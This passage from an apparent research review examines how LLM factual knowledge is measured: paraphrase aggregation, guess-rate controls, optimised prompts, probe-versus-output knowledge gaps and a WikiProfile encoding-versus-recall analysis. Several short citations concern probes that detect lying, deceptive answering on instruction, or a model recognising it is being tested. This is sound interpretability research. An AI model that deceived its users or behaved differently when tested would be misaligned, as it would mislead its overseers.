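For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, this gives (0.97 − 0.73) / 0.27, or 89%. The result equals K, the share of facts the model knows, if every known fact succeeds at least once and unknown facts succeed at rate B. Under those assumptions, A = K + (1 − K)B, and solving for K gives the formula.

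### When a model just answers more often

A model can also get more answers right by declining less often. Faghih and colleagues tested whether models could use paraphrases to recover facts they had failed to state. In a single prompt, each model wrote several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question and then gave one final answer. Six of the seven models gave more right answers than with the original prompt. Faghih and colleagues take this as a sign that the method helps retrieve stored knowledge.

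The results look different when we count how many questions each model attempted. The last column below shows right answers as a share of attempted answers, and each arrow goes from the result with the original prompt to the result with self-paraphrasing.

| Model | Right | Attempted | Right among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 48.7% → 80.5% | 18.9% → 15.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 89.4% → 92.0% | 44.1% → 45.4% |
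| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 46.4% → 37.3% | 45.0% → 49.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 43.2% → 59.8% | 9.3% → 9.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 4.7% → 12.8% | 21.3% → 15.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.9% → 22.9% | 17.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 51.0% → 80.3% | 5.3% → 5.0% |

GPT-3.5's right answers rose by 3.1 points, but its wrong answers rose by 28.7, so its answers became less reliable. Answers from Llama-3.1 8B and both Qwen models also became less reliable, though the original figures for Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 are based on very few attempts. GPT-4o, by contrast, answered fewer questions and got a larger share of those right.

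The strongest evidence for the method comes from GPT-4.1, whose right answers rose by 2.4 points while its wrong answers rose by only 0.2. Llama-3 8B improved slightly on both measures. Even for GPT-3.5, about one in ten of the additional answers was right, which is probably more than blind guessing would achieve on SimpleQA. Some of these answers may draw on stored facts about questions that GPT-3.5 had previously left unanswered. But an instruction to answer even when unsure might have produced them just as well, and the experiment didn't test that.

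### How many right answers are enough?

Counting the right answers gives more information than checking whether there was at least one. Suppose a model knows 40% of the facts in a test. Under each wording, it answers a known fact correctly 80% of the time and guesses an unknown one correctly 5% of the time, with all answers independent. Over ten wordings, average accuracy is then 35%, all-wordings accuracy is 4% and any-wording accuracy is 64%. Any-wording accuracy is far above the true 40% because the model has a 40% chance of guessing an unknown fact correctly at least once. Correcting for these guesses gives (0.64 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.40, the share of facts the model knows.

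For an individual fact, Bayes' rule turns the count of right answers into a probability that the model knows it. A known fact gets exactly four right answers out of ten with a probability of 0.0055, and a guessed one with a probability of 0.00096. The chance that the model knows a fact with four right answers is therefore:

(0.4 × 0.0055) / (0.4 × 0.0055 + 0.6 × 0.00096) = 79%

With three right answers the chance is 5%, and with one it is almost zero. In this model, a single success is strong evidence of a guess, because a fact recalled 80% of the time would hardly ever be missed in nine of ten tries. Faghih and colleagues conclude the opposite.

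Real models probably don't divide facts so neatly. Some facts may come out under only a few wordings, perhaps because the model has stored them weakly. Suppose that 40% of the facts are well known, 20% are stored but recalled only 20% of the time, and 40% are missing:

| Right answers out of 10 | Probability if recalled 20% of the time | Probability if guessed | Chance the fact is stored, without weak facts | Chance the fact is stored, with weak facts |
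|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.60 | almost 0% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.32 | almost 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.1% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 5% | 91% |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 79% | 98% |

One right answer out of ten is nearly as likely for a weakly recalled fact (0.27) as for a guess (0.32), so an evaluator cannot tell them apart from the count alone. The conclusion depends on how many weakly recalled facts the evaluator assumed at the start. Two right answers almost certainly indicate a guess in one version of the model, but probably indicate a stored fact in the other.

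A high count of right answers is weaker evidence of knowledge when the wordings are similar. Suppose the ten wordings are really two groups of five near-copies, and the model always gives the same answer within a group. A single lucky guess then produces five right answers. The probability of getting exactly five right by guessing rises from 0.006% to 9.5%, and in the version without weak facts, the chance that the model knows the fact falls from 99.7% to 69%.

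### Stable errors and unstable right answers

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) classify answers by whether they are right and whether they stay the same when the prompt changes. They use "prompt multiplicity" to mean that different prompts give a model similar accuracy but different answers to individual questions. They tested 16 open models, the newest from the Llama 3 family, on eight multiple-choice benchmarks.

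They compute the consistency of the answers to each question across prompts, and count an answer as stable if the consistency is at least 0.8. With ten prompts, at least nine answers must match. This gives three classes: stable right answers, stable errors and "randomness". The third class contains all unstable answers, including right ones, because a right answer that depends on the prompt could easily have been wrong.

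In one example, the models must choose a treatment for a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Llama3-8B changes its answer when the evaluator shuffles the options. Its instruction-tuned version always picks tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. A single-prompt test would record the same error for both.

Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both scored about 35% on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, but Llama2 changed its answer at least once on about 60% of the questions, compared with only 31% for Llama3. Most errors on TruthfulQA were stable, as expected from a test built around common misconceptions, while answers on Med-HALT were much more random. Accuracy on these two benchmarks was typically 25% to 30%, but models gave stable right answers to only 15% to 20% of the questions.

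An unstable right answer may still come from a stored fact. Ganesh and colleagues deliberately leave this open, since a user who gets conflicting answers faces the same problem whether the model is guessing or recalling poorly. Their figures are also weak evidence about rewording, because most of the prompts only shuffled the options or the solved examples, and they did not check that their paraphrases kept the original meaning. Multiple choice also makes lucky guesses especially common. With four options and ten independent guesses, a model with no knowledge would be right at least once on 94% of questions.

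Ganesh and colleagues tested four common uncertainty scores on three benchmarks, comparing average scores across 16 models. The scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of 12 comparisons, but between right and wrong answers in only six. They conclude that such scores detect consistency and not correctness. That is somewhat too strong, since the scores did differ by correctness in half the comparisons, but a low uncertainty score cannot rule out a stable error. A high score also doesn't show whether an unstable right answer was a guess.

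### Measuring the guess rate

The simplest control for guessing is to sample one wording as many times as there are wordings in the paraphrase set. If ten wordings produce the right answer for 49% of facts and ten samples of the original wording do so for 47%, most of the gain comes from having ten attempts. Both conditions need the same sampling temperature. Faghih and colleagues did not run this control because they regard repeated sampling as a complementary test.

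This control separates the effect of rewording from that of repetition, but not recall from guessing, because a model can guess in either condition. To check for guessing, the evaluator can remove the subject from the prompt. If a model completes "The native language of this person is ___" with "French", the same answer for a named person is weak evidence that the model knows anything about them. This test also exposes wordings that give the answer away, such as LPAQA's "tirthankara" prompt.

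Removing the subject also removes any hint in the name, so a model that gives Rome as the birthplace of everyone with an Italian name would pass the previous test. Swapping the subject can detect this kind of guessing. The evaluator puts a different subject of the same kind into every wording and counts how often the model still gives the original object. An invented person with an Italian name works well. A famous Italian is a poor choice because a model that knows his birthplace will give it instead of guessing, which makes the guess rate look too low. A real substitute may also share the original object, so the evaluator has to exclude such cases.

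The evaluator should ask the swapped questions in every wording in the paraphrase set. If the model gives the original object under at least one of ten wordings for 30% of the invented subjects, then 30% is the baseline for any-wording accuracy. The evaluator doesn't have to assume anything about whether the guesses are independent, because the measured rate already includes the effect of any repeated or nearly identical wordings.

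### Prompts that supply the answer

The risk of false successes grows when a program searches for the prompt that works best. OptiPrompt, a method by Zhong and colleagues, replaces the words between the subject and the blank with a few lists of numbers, like those the model normally receives for words. Training on 800 known facts per relation adjusts these numbers to make the right objects more probable, while BERT itself stays unchanged. The best version raised BERT-base's score on LAMA from 31.1% with handwritten prompts to 48.6%.

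Zhong and colleagues repeated the training on a copy of BERT with random parameters to find out whether the prompts were retrieving facts from BERT or learning them from the training data. The random copy had no stored facts, yet OptiPrompt still produced some right answers. Most came from prompts that made the model give the relation's most common object. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for real words, got no right answers from the random copy, but on the normal BERT it also found prompts that made the model give the most common object. For the office a person held, it found the string "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", which produced "bishop" for every subject in the test.

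Zhong and colleagues then split LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact counted as easy if at least one of three controls could predict it from the training data. One control was the program that uses words in names. The other two were BERT models trained on the same data, one with all its parameters randomised beforehand and the other with only its word representations randomised. About 31% of the facts were easy.

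| Method | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompts | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| LPAQA's paraphrased prompts | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of its apparent success is probably learned guessing. OptiPrompt's gain of 8.7 points on the hard facts is better evidence of recall, but it is not conclusive, because facts that these three controls fail to predict may still be predictable in some other way.

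A prompt tuned for a single fact carries a more direct risk, because the search is given the answer the prompt has to produce. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, use such a search to find facts that no ordinary wording brings out. The search starts from existing paraphrases and changes them step by step to raise the probability of the right answer. A penalty keeps the new prompt's hidden state close to that of the original question, so that the meaning stays roughly the same. Yin and colleagues count a fact as within a model's "knowledge boundary" if at least one prompt produces the right answer.

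The method was checked on false facts from the CounterFact dataset. A success there means that the model gave the false object, so a good method should rarely succeed.

| Model and facts | One wording | Any wording | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B, true facts (ParaRel) | 34.4% | 54.8% | 71.4% |
| LLaMA2 7B, false facts | 1.3% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| GPT-2, true facts (ParaRel) | 9.3% | 18.2% | 47.7% |
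| GPT-2, false facts | 1.1% | 3.0% | 2.8% |

The search produced hardly more false answers than ordinary paraphrases did, so it does not simply force a model to produce whatever answer the evaluator wants. The question format mattered much more. When Yin and colleagues asked LLaMA2 whether a statement was true, it accepted at least one wording for 44.2% of the true facts and 36.5% of the false ones.

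The low rates for false facts probably understate how often a model guesses a true one. A false object is harder to elicit when the model has stored the real one, and it may also be less plausible for the subject. When a model has stored nothing, a prompt that slightly favours a likely answer may be enough to produce it. GPT-2's rise from 18.2% to 47.7% could therefore include many improved guesses. Yin and colleagues' search succeeded on none of the invented biological facts they tried, but ordinary prompts also scored zero there, so these answers may just be very hard to guess. A better control would use invented people with ordinary birthplaces, occupations and native languages, drawn in the same proportions as in the real test.

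## How much of the gap between internal and stated knowledge does aggregation remove?

No published study appears to have measured how much of the gap aggregation removes. The main evidence for a probe-generation gap comes from *Inside-Out*, which used one wording per fact, and studies that use many wordings rarely look at hidden states. *LUMOS* (October 2026), a paper on how facts pass from training data into a model's answers, still describes work on the gap and work on rewording as separate lines of research. For now, one can only work out how aggregation could affect the gap and how an experiment could test it.

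### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge by how often a score ranks a right answer above a plausible wrong one of the same type. Different ways of writing an answer count as separate candidates. For a scoring function S and one wording q, the measure is the share of pairs in which the right answer a scores strictly higher than the wrong answer w:

K_q = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (number of all pairs)

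K for the fact is the average of K_q over all wordings of the question. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order under every wording, and 0 otherwise. The term "hidden knowledge" applies when the internal score is higher than every external score by a statistically significant margin.

The experiment tested three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 1,700 questions each. Each question asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and unambiguous. The candidate answers to each question were the model's one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers. For 64% of questions, the samples did not include the reference answer, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

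Qwen2.5 14B, a larger model from another family, labeled the candidate answers as right or wrong. The researchers checked 1,080 of its labels by hand and estimated its accuracy at over 99%, but about 9% of the manufacturer answers it labeled right were wrong. Labeling errors matter most for K*, because one wrong label can change it from 1 to 0.

The probe was compared with three external scores: the answer's raw probability, the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and P(True). For P(True), the evaluator shows the model the question with a proposed answer and asks it to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. The score is the probability of "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B".

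The researchers trained the probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly. For each question, they used the model's right answer and a wrong one that they sampled at a high temperature. If they had included questions the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew any answer, which doesn't help rank candidate answers to the same question.

The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and relation. Its K was higher than the best external score's by 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The average across the three models was 40%, which implies roughly 49% for Mistral. These percentages are relative, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 counts as a gap of 40%.

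### The choice of external score

The Volvo B58 question shows how much the gap depends on what the evaluator compares the probe with. These are Gemma's scores for six candidates:

| Candidate | Right? | Raw probability | Per token | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
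| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. P(True) ranks five of them correctly, scoring "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two. "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", which counts as a failure. The probe's lead is 0.625 over raw probability and 0.375 over P(True), so asking Gemma to check an answer instead of producing one removes 40% of the gap on this question without any rewording.

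P(True) was also the best external score for every model and relation. Without it, Llama's gap would have been much larger. But P(True) measures whether a model can confirm a proposed answer. A user who asks the question depends on the answer the model writes, and the gap is wider for written answers.

Surface-form competition explains part of the gap. K compares every right string with every wrong one, so raw probability gets some pairs wrong when a right answer has a rare form, even if the model often gives the same answer in another form. When Gekhman and colleagues added the key's exact answer to the candidates, the average K* for raw probability fell in 7 of the 12 combinations, because the model had ranked another form of the right answer first but not the form in the key.

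Villuri and colleagues argue more broadly that most of what earlier studies call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. In their logic task, the probe outperformed the output scores by 0.076 with the smallest model and by 0.008 with an 8-billion-parameter model. Their conclusion is too strong for factual recall. A constant bias like the one towards YES cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score for a question does not change the candidates' order, and therefore does not change K.

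Their advice to give the output scores a fair chance does apply here. The probe in *Inside-Out* was trained on 2,000 questions with labelled answers, while the external scores had no training. A small classifier trained on the same labels, with the three external scores as inputs, would still count as external under the definition because it would use only output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues did not test one. In one of its measures, *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) makes an even weaker comparison, between a probe and the model's final choice alone, so any bias toward a particular option adds to the gap.

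A large gap in K also doesn't mean the probe can recover many answers. Choosing the sample that the probe scored highest out of 1,000 raised accuracy from 22.1% with greedy decoding to 25.4% for Llama, but only from 22.7% to 23.7% for Gemma, which had the largest gap. K counts every pair in the right order, including pairs far below the top of the list.

### One wording per fact

K is defined over all wordings of a question, but the experiment used only the source dataset's wording, to limit computation. All the questions in a relation therefore share a template, and some templates are awkward, such as "Which company is [X] produced by?" and "What music label is [X] represented by?". A template that suits a model badly could lower the external scores for all roughly 430 facts in its relation.

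The restriction matters most for the study's most surprising result, that the probe sometimes ranked the key's answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. On average, all 1,000 samples were wrong for 56% of questions, and the surprising result occurred for 9% of questions. The figure was 7.2% when the researchers also required the answer to have a raw probability below 1%. They see the result as a fundamental limit on what models can generate.

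The gap may only reflect a limit on what models generate in response to one wording. An answer with a probability of one in 10,000 under that wording could have a probability of 5% under another, where a hundred samples would include it 99% of the time. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes another test that needs no hidden states. The evaluator supplies the answer's first token, and the model must produce the rest. As a control, the evaluator also supplies first tokens of wrong answers that are of the same type and equally likely beforehand.

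Changes in the probe's scores, rather than in the generated answers, might also shrink the 9%. That figure counts questions on which the probe was perfect under one wording, and it probably achieved some of those perfect scores by small margins. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo" 0.080 and "BMW Group" 0.065, so a slight change in these values under another wording would end its perfect score. A fair test would select questions using one wording and then examine both the probe and the generated answers under others.

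### What averaging and pooling can do

Averaging K over wordings makes the measurement steadier but doesn't close the gap. For example, if the probe's K is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three wordings and the external score's K is 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, an evaluator who picks one wording at random finds a gap of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.1. The expected gap is 0.2, which is also what an evaluator finds by averaging all three wordings. Paraphrases could still widen or narrow the gap reported in *Inside-Out*, because its templates may be better or worse than a typical wording.

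Pooling can change the expected gap, because it combines the scores before ranking the answers. The difference is easiest to see with the margin, the right answer's score minus that of its strongest wrong rival. Here the same wrong answer is the strongest rival under all three wordings:

| Margins under three wordings | Share of wordings ranked correctly | Pooled margin | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
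| +2.0, −0.5, −0.5 | 1/3 | +0.33 | Right |
| −2.0, +0.5, +0.5 | 2/3 | −0.33 | Wrong |

In the first case, one wording favours the right answer strongly enough to outweigh two weak errors. In the second, one strong error outweighs two weak successes, so pooling misses a fact that the model usually ranks correctly. A test with equal numbers of both cases would score 50% with or without pooling. Pooling therefore helps only if large margins favour right answers more often than wrong ones.

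With several wrong answers, the strongest rival may change from one wording to the next, which gives pooling a further advantage. The pooled margin is never smaller than the average of the separate margins:

pooled margin ≥ average margin

Equality holds if the highest-scoring wrong answer is the same for every rephrasing. A positive average margin guarantees that the pooled answer is right, but the pooled answer can still be right when the average margin is negative.

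The gain from pooling depends on how much the wordings differ. Suppose the right answer's margin over a single rival is normally distributed across wordings, with a standard deviation of 1. If the average margin is +0.25, the right answer outscores the rival in just under 60% of wordings, and pooling ten independent wordings raises its chance of outscoring the rival to 79%. If the average is −0.25, pooling lowers that chance from 40% to 21%. When the wordings are so similar that their margins have a correlation of 0.5, pooling raises the 60% only to 63%. An evaluator who finds that pooling hardly affects the gap may therefore have used wordings that were too similar.

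### Why the probe needs the same wordings

Because pooling may improve the probe's scores too, the evaluator has to pool both sides over the same wordings. Let E be the average K of the external score and I that of the probe. For "single", the evaluator computes K under each wording and averages the results. For "pooled", the evaluator combines the scores first. The share of the gap removed is then:

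share removed = 1 − (I_pooled − E_pooled) / (I_single − E_single)

Here is an invented example in which the single-wording gap is 40% in relative terms, as in *Inside-Out*:

| | External score | Probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single wording | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Pooled over the same wordings | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.18 |

Pooling both the probe and the external score removes 25% of the gap. If the evaluator pooled only the external score, the gap would appear to fall by 42%, from 0.24 to 0.14. The extra 17 points would come from giving the external score more information than the probe. The share removed can be negative if pooling helps the probe more than the external score.

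The evaluator should also say whether the calculation uses absolute or relative gaps. In the example, the relative gap falls from 40% to 26%, a reduction of about 36%. K cannot exceed 1, so pooling can barely improve a probe that is already almost perfect. The gap may then shrink partly because only the external score has much room to improve.

Comparing any-wording accuracy with a single-wording probe is even worse. A random score ranks a right answer above a given wrong one half the time, and over ten wordings it does so at least once with a probability of 99.9%. Any-wording accuracy also requires the answer key, because the evaluator counts a success if any wording succeeds, whereas a pooled score must give one ranking without the key.

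Faghih and colleagues treat as latent knowledge the extra accuracy a model gets when a question counts as correct if any wording, not just the original, produces the right answer. They find that this gain tends to be largest for models of mid-level ability and smaller for the strongest ones. This is a different sense of "latent" from the one in *Inside-Out*, because the model states the answer under at least one wording. The figures from Faghih and colleagues include no measurements from hidden states, so they can't be used to work out how much of a probe's lead over stated answers would remain after aggregation.

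Other results on rewording are little help in estimating the size of the effect. LPAQA's weighted prompts raised BERT's accuracy, but majority voting hardly changed GPT-4.1's, and Janeiro and colleagues narrowed a language gap that did not involve probes.

### Do probes depend on wording?

The evidence suggests that probe scores depend on wording, though it is unclear how strongly ordinary paraphrases affect them. If a probe gave the same scores for every wording, pooling its scores across wordings would change nothing, and the single-wording probe would be a fair standard.

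Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested how well ten models separate true statements from false ones after superficial changes to the text. They added typos and stray punctuation, inverted the word order ("Much to learn, you still have"), or translated the statements into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so the results don't merely reflect probes failing on unfamiliar text.

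The measure was AUC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. With Llama 3.1 8B and simple factual statements, a linear probe, a non-linear probe and P(True) all reached at least 0.96 on the original text. All three got worse as the text became less probable to the model, and P(True) declined about one and a half times as fast as the linear probe (slopes of −0.64 and −0.43). Because unusual text hurt the external score more than the internal one here, pooling scores over rephrasings might recover part of the gap.

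Larger models could behave differently. Across the Llama sizes that Haller and colleagues tested, the non-linear probe declined most steeply with the 70-billion-parameter model, while P(True) became slightly more robust as models grew. They conclude that models learn shallow representations of knowledge, which is a strong conclusion to draw from misspelled and oddly ordered sentences. They acknowledge that more natural rewordings would be a better test but are hard to produce automatically.

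*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) used paraphrases to test models fine-tuned on wrong answers. A direction in the hidden states separated honest from dishonest responses almost perfectly on the original kind of question, but its AUC was only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased held-out questions. The result was almost the same whether the paraphrase replaced words, changed the structure, or translated the question into another language and back. Some of the drop may therefore come from the new questions rather than the rewording.

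Other studies found smaller effects. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a correctness probe's AUC fell 7.2%, from 0.998 to about 0.93, when it was tested on reworded answers to unseen questions. But the rewording only added openings such as "To be precise," to the answers and left the questions unchanged. *Did you lie?* (2026) trained a separate lie-detection probe on models' replies to each of three versions of a follow-up question. Median accuracy was 82% for "Did you lie?" and 79% for the versions that asked about honesty and truthfulness, and the best version varied from model to model.

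Adding more facts cannot correct a probe that depends on the wording of its prompt. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions in hidden states meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Two directions built from the same prompt framing but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction, while two built from different framings had a similarity of only 0.37.

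Noël also estimated how reliably such scores rank four models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Unlimited test items would raise reliability to only 0.02, but unlimited framings would raise it to 0.54. These directions come from subtracting average hidden states, without labelled right and wrong answers, so the figures may not apply to a trained factual probe. They are still a good reason to train and test factual probes on several wordings.

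Model ability also matters. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though any AUC above 0.5 counted as success. The larger model's result seems to conflict with the steep decline that Haller and colleagues found in a 70B model. However, negated statements still read naturally, and when Haller and colleagues tested negation on a smaller Llama model, it did not lower their non-linear probe's AUC.

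### What else a probe might detect

A gap that remains after pooling need not consist of facts the model could state. A probe that classifies single answers may detect only uncertainty. For example, it could detect that the model is unsure of "BMW" without containing any information that points to "Volvo". Gekhman and colleagues reduce this risk by ranking answers to the same question, so general uncertainty about the question cannot help distinguish them.

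Plausibility is harder to exclude. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from their logic task, the probe's AUC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817, so the conclusion alone provided much of the signal. When the false conclusions only swapped the roles of two things in the true one, the probe's AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

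The short names in *Inside-Out* offer fewer such clues, but may still offer some. The answer in the key is always a real person or company, while a wrong sample may be an invented name. The probe's wrong training examples came from high-temperature sampling, which often produces odd text, so the probe could have learned to score real names higher.

An evaluator can check this by adding to the candidates the correct answer to a different question about the same relation, such as the name of another person's spouse. If the probe often ranks that name first, it is detecting something other than the fact. A preference for answers the model finds likely cannot explain the probe's high scores for answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples.

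The probe probably doesn't create the information. Bao and colleagues trained probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random parameters and obtained AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the normal model. But the model may make little use of what a probe reads. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using Gemma-2-9B, one of the three models in *Inside-Out*. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to split its hidden states into many separate features.

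Tiwari and colleagues found that only 12 of the 100 features that aligned best with a truth probe were also among the 100 that most affected the model's own choice between "True" and "False". Removing features from both groups changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. If the factual probe in *Inside-Out* also relies on features with little influence on the output, part of the gap could remain under any set of wordings.

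### How to run the missing experiment

A direct test could keep most of the design of *Inside-Out* and add paraphrases on both sides:

1. **Hold out facts and wordings.** Train the probe on facts that don't appear in the test, and ask about each of them in several wordings. Keep some wordings for the test only, to see whether the probe works on phrasing it has not met.
2. **Write and check about ten wordings per question.** None should add information. "Who makes the Volvo B58 bus?" is not a fair paraphrase, because the word "bus" rules out the BMW engine.
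3. **Build one list of candidates per fact.** Sample 100 answers under each wording, add the answer in the key, and judge each distinct answer once. Use the same list for every wording and every score.
4. **Score every candidate under every wording.** Include raw probability, P(True), the probe, and a classifier trained on the external scores alone with the same labels as the probe.
5. **Compute single and pooled K for every score.** Use separate facts to choose the best external score and the pooling rule, then calculate the share of the gap removed on the test facts.

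The candidate answers have to come from all the wordings. If they came only from the original question, the wrong answers would be those the model is most likely to give under that wording. The external score would then be too low for the original and too high for the paraphrases, and pooling would seem to close more of the gap than it does. The evaluator can also group strings with the same meaning before comparing answers, or report K with and without grouping, to separate surface-form competition from the effect of rewording the question.

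Pooling also requires scores on a comparable scale. If a probe's scores were widely spread under one wording and bunched under another, the first wording would dominate the average. Converting the probe's probabilities to log-odds and giving each wording's scores the same spread would prevent this. P(True) scores need the same treatment.

The evaluator can estimate the margin of error by resampling the facts many times and recomputing the share of the gap removed each time. Repeating the analysis with one wording left out each time would show whether the result depends on a single wording. Both checks matter because the share is a ratio with the gap under single wordings as its denominator, so it is very unstable when that gap is small.

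The amount of computation looks manageable. With 1,700 facts, ten wordings and 50 candidates per fact, there are 850,000 combinations to score. One pass through the model gives both the raw probability and the hidden state for the probe, and a second gives P(True), so scoring takes about 1.7 million short passes per model. *Inside-Out* already sampled about 1.7 million answers from each model, and taking 100 samples under each of ten wordings gives the same total as taking 1,000 under one. Checking the paraphrases and judging a more varied set of answers would add work.

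The same samples would test the claim about answers that models never produce. For each question where the probe's top-ranked answer under the original wording never appeared in the samples for that wording, the evaluator can look for it in the samples from the other nine wordings. The evaluator should also draw 900 new samples under the original wording as a control, because a rare answer can appear in a second batch without any rewording.

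## Are facts that models fail to state missing or hard to recall?

Researchers can test whether a model has stored a fact by showing it the text from which it probably learned the fact, stopping just before the answer. If the model completes the text correctly but fails to answer an ordinary question about the fact, the problem is probably recall. Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark on this idea and concluded that the strongest models they tested had stored nearly all of its 2,150 facts but could not reliably recall many of them.

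### Separate tests for storage and recall

The facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. One is that the Scottish band Love and Money was formed by the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the group Friends Again. The subject is the name that comes first in the text (here, the band), and the object is the one that comes later (Paterson).

Calderon and colleagues call a fact "encoded" if the model passes at least one of two tests. In the first, the model receives the Wikipedia text up to the object, typically about 100 words, and has to continue it. In the second, a question replaces the unfinished last sentence, because chat models sometimes continue a text in a way that is valid but doesn't state the fact.

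A fact is "known" if the model answers four questions correctly without the passage. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions ask for the band. In each pair, one question is worded much like Wikipedia and the other is conversational, such as "Which band was formed by Bobby Paterson with three guys from Friends Again?"

The model gives eight sampled answers to each question. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grades them, and answers that are only partly right or don't attempt the question are left out. The grade for a question q is:

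g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

The model passes if g(q) is above 0.5. Calderon and colleagues measured knowledge with and without "thinking", the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. They measured encoding only without thinking, because a model that thinks might work out an answer from other facts.

These tests sort the facts into five profiles:

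| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
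| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, 26% of all facts for Gemini and 34% for GPT-5 were encoded but not known. With thinking, these shares fell to 11% and 12%.

Calderon and colleagues' figures for the Gemma models support their conclusion that larger models store more facts, but not their conclusion that larger models do not necessarily recall better. The 1B model directly recalled about 6% of the facts it encoded, and the 27B model about 47%. The number of recall failures does grow with size, but mainly because larger models have more encoded facts to fail on.

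The high encoding rates also apply only to fairly prominent facts, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4.1 encoded 96% of the WikiProfile facts, but in tests by Faghih and colleagues it answered only 49% of SimpleQA questions under at least one wording. SimpleQA questions cover harder facts and come without a passage to help.

### How much of the gap do the definitions create?

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four questions. This difference would produce a gap even if the passage gave the model no help. Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time on each of the six tasks. It then has a 94% chance of passing any one task by getting at least five of eight answers right. It would pass at least one encoding test for 99.7% of facts, but all four knowledge questions for only 79%. About a fifth of the facts would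 therefore count as encoded but not known.

Calderon and colleagues chose the two rules deliberately, reasoning that reproducing a fact once shows that the model stored it, while someone who knows a fact should be able to state it however the question is phrased. That is a reasonable definition of reliable knowledge, but it makes the difference between the two percentages a poor measure of how much harder recall is than storage.

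Without thinking, GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, but it met the stricter rule of answering all four questions correctly for only about 65%. Roughly half of its failures were therefore on the reversed questions alone. The other half are better evidence of a recall problem, because the direct questions ask for the same object as the encoding tests.

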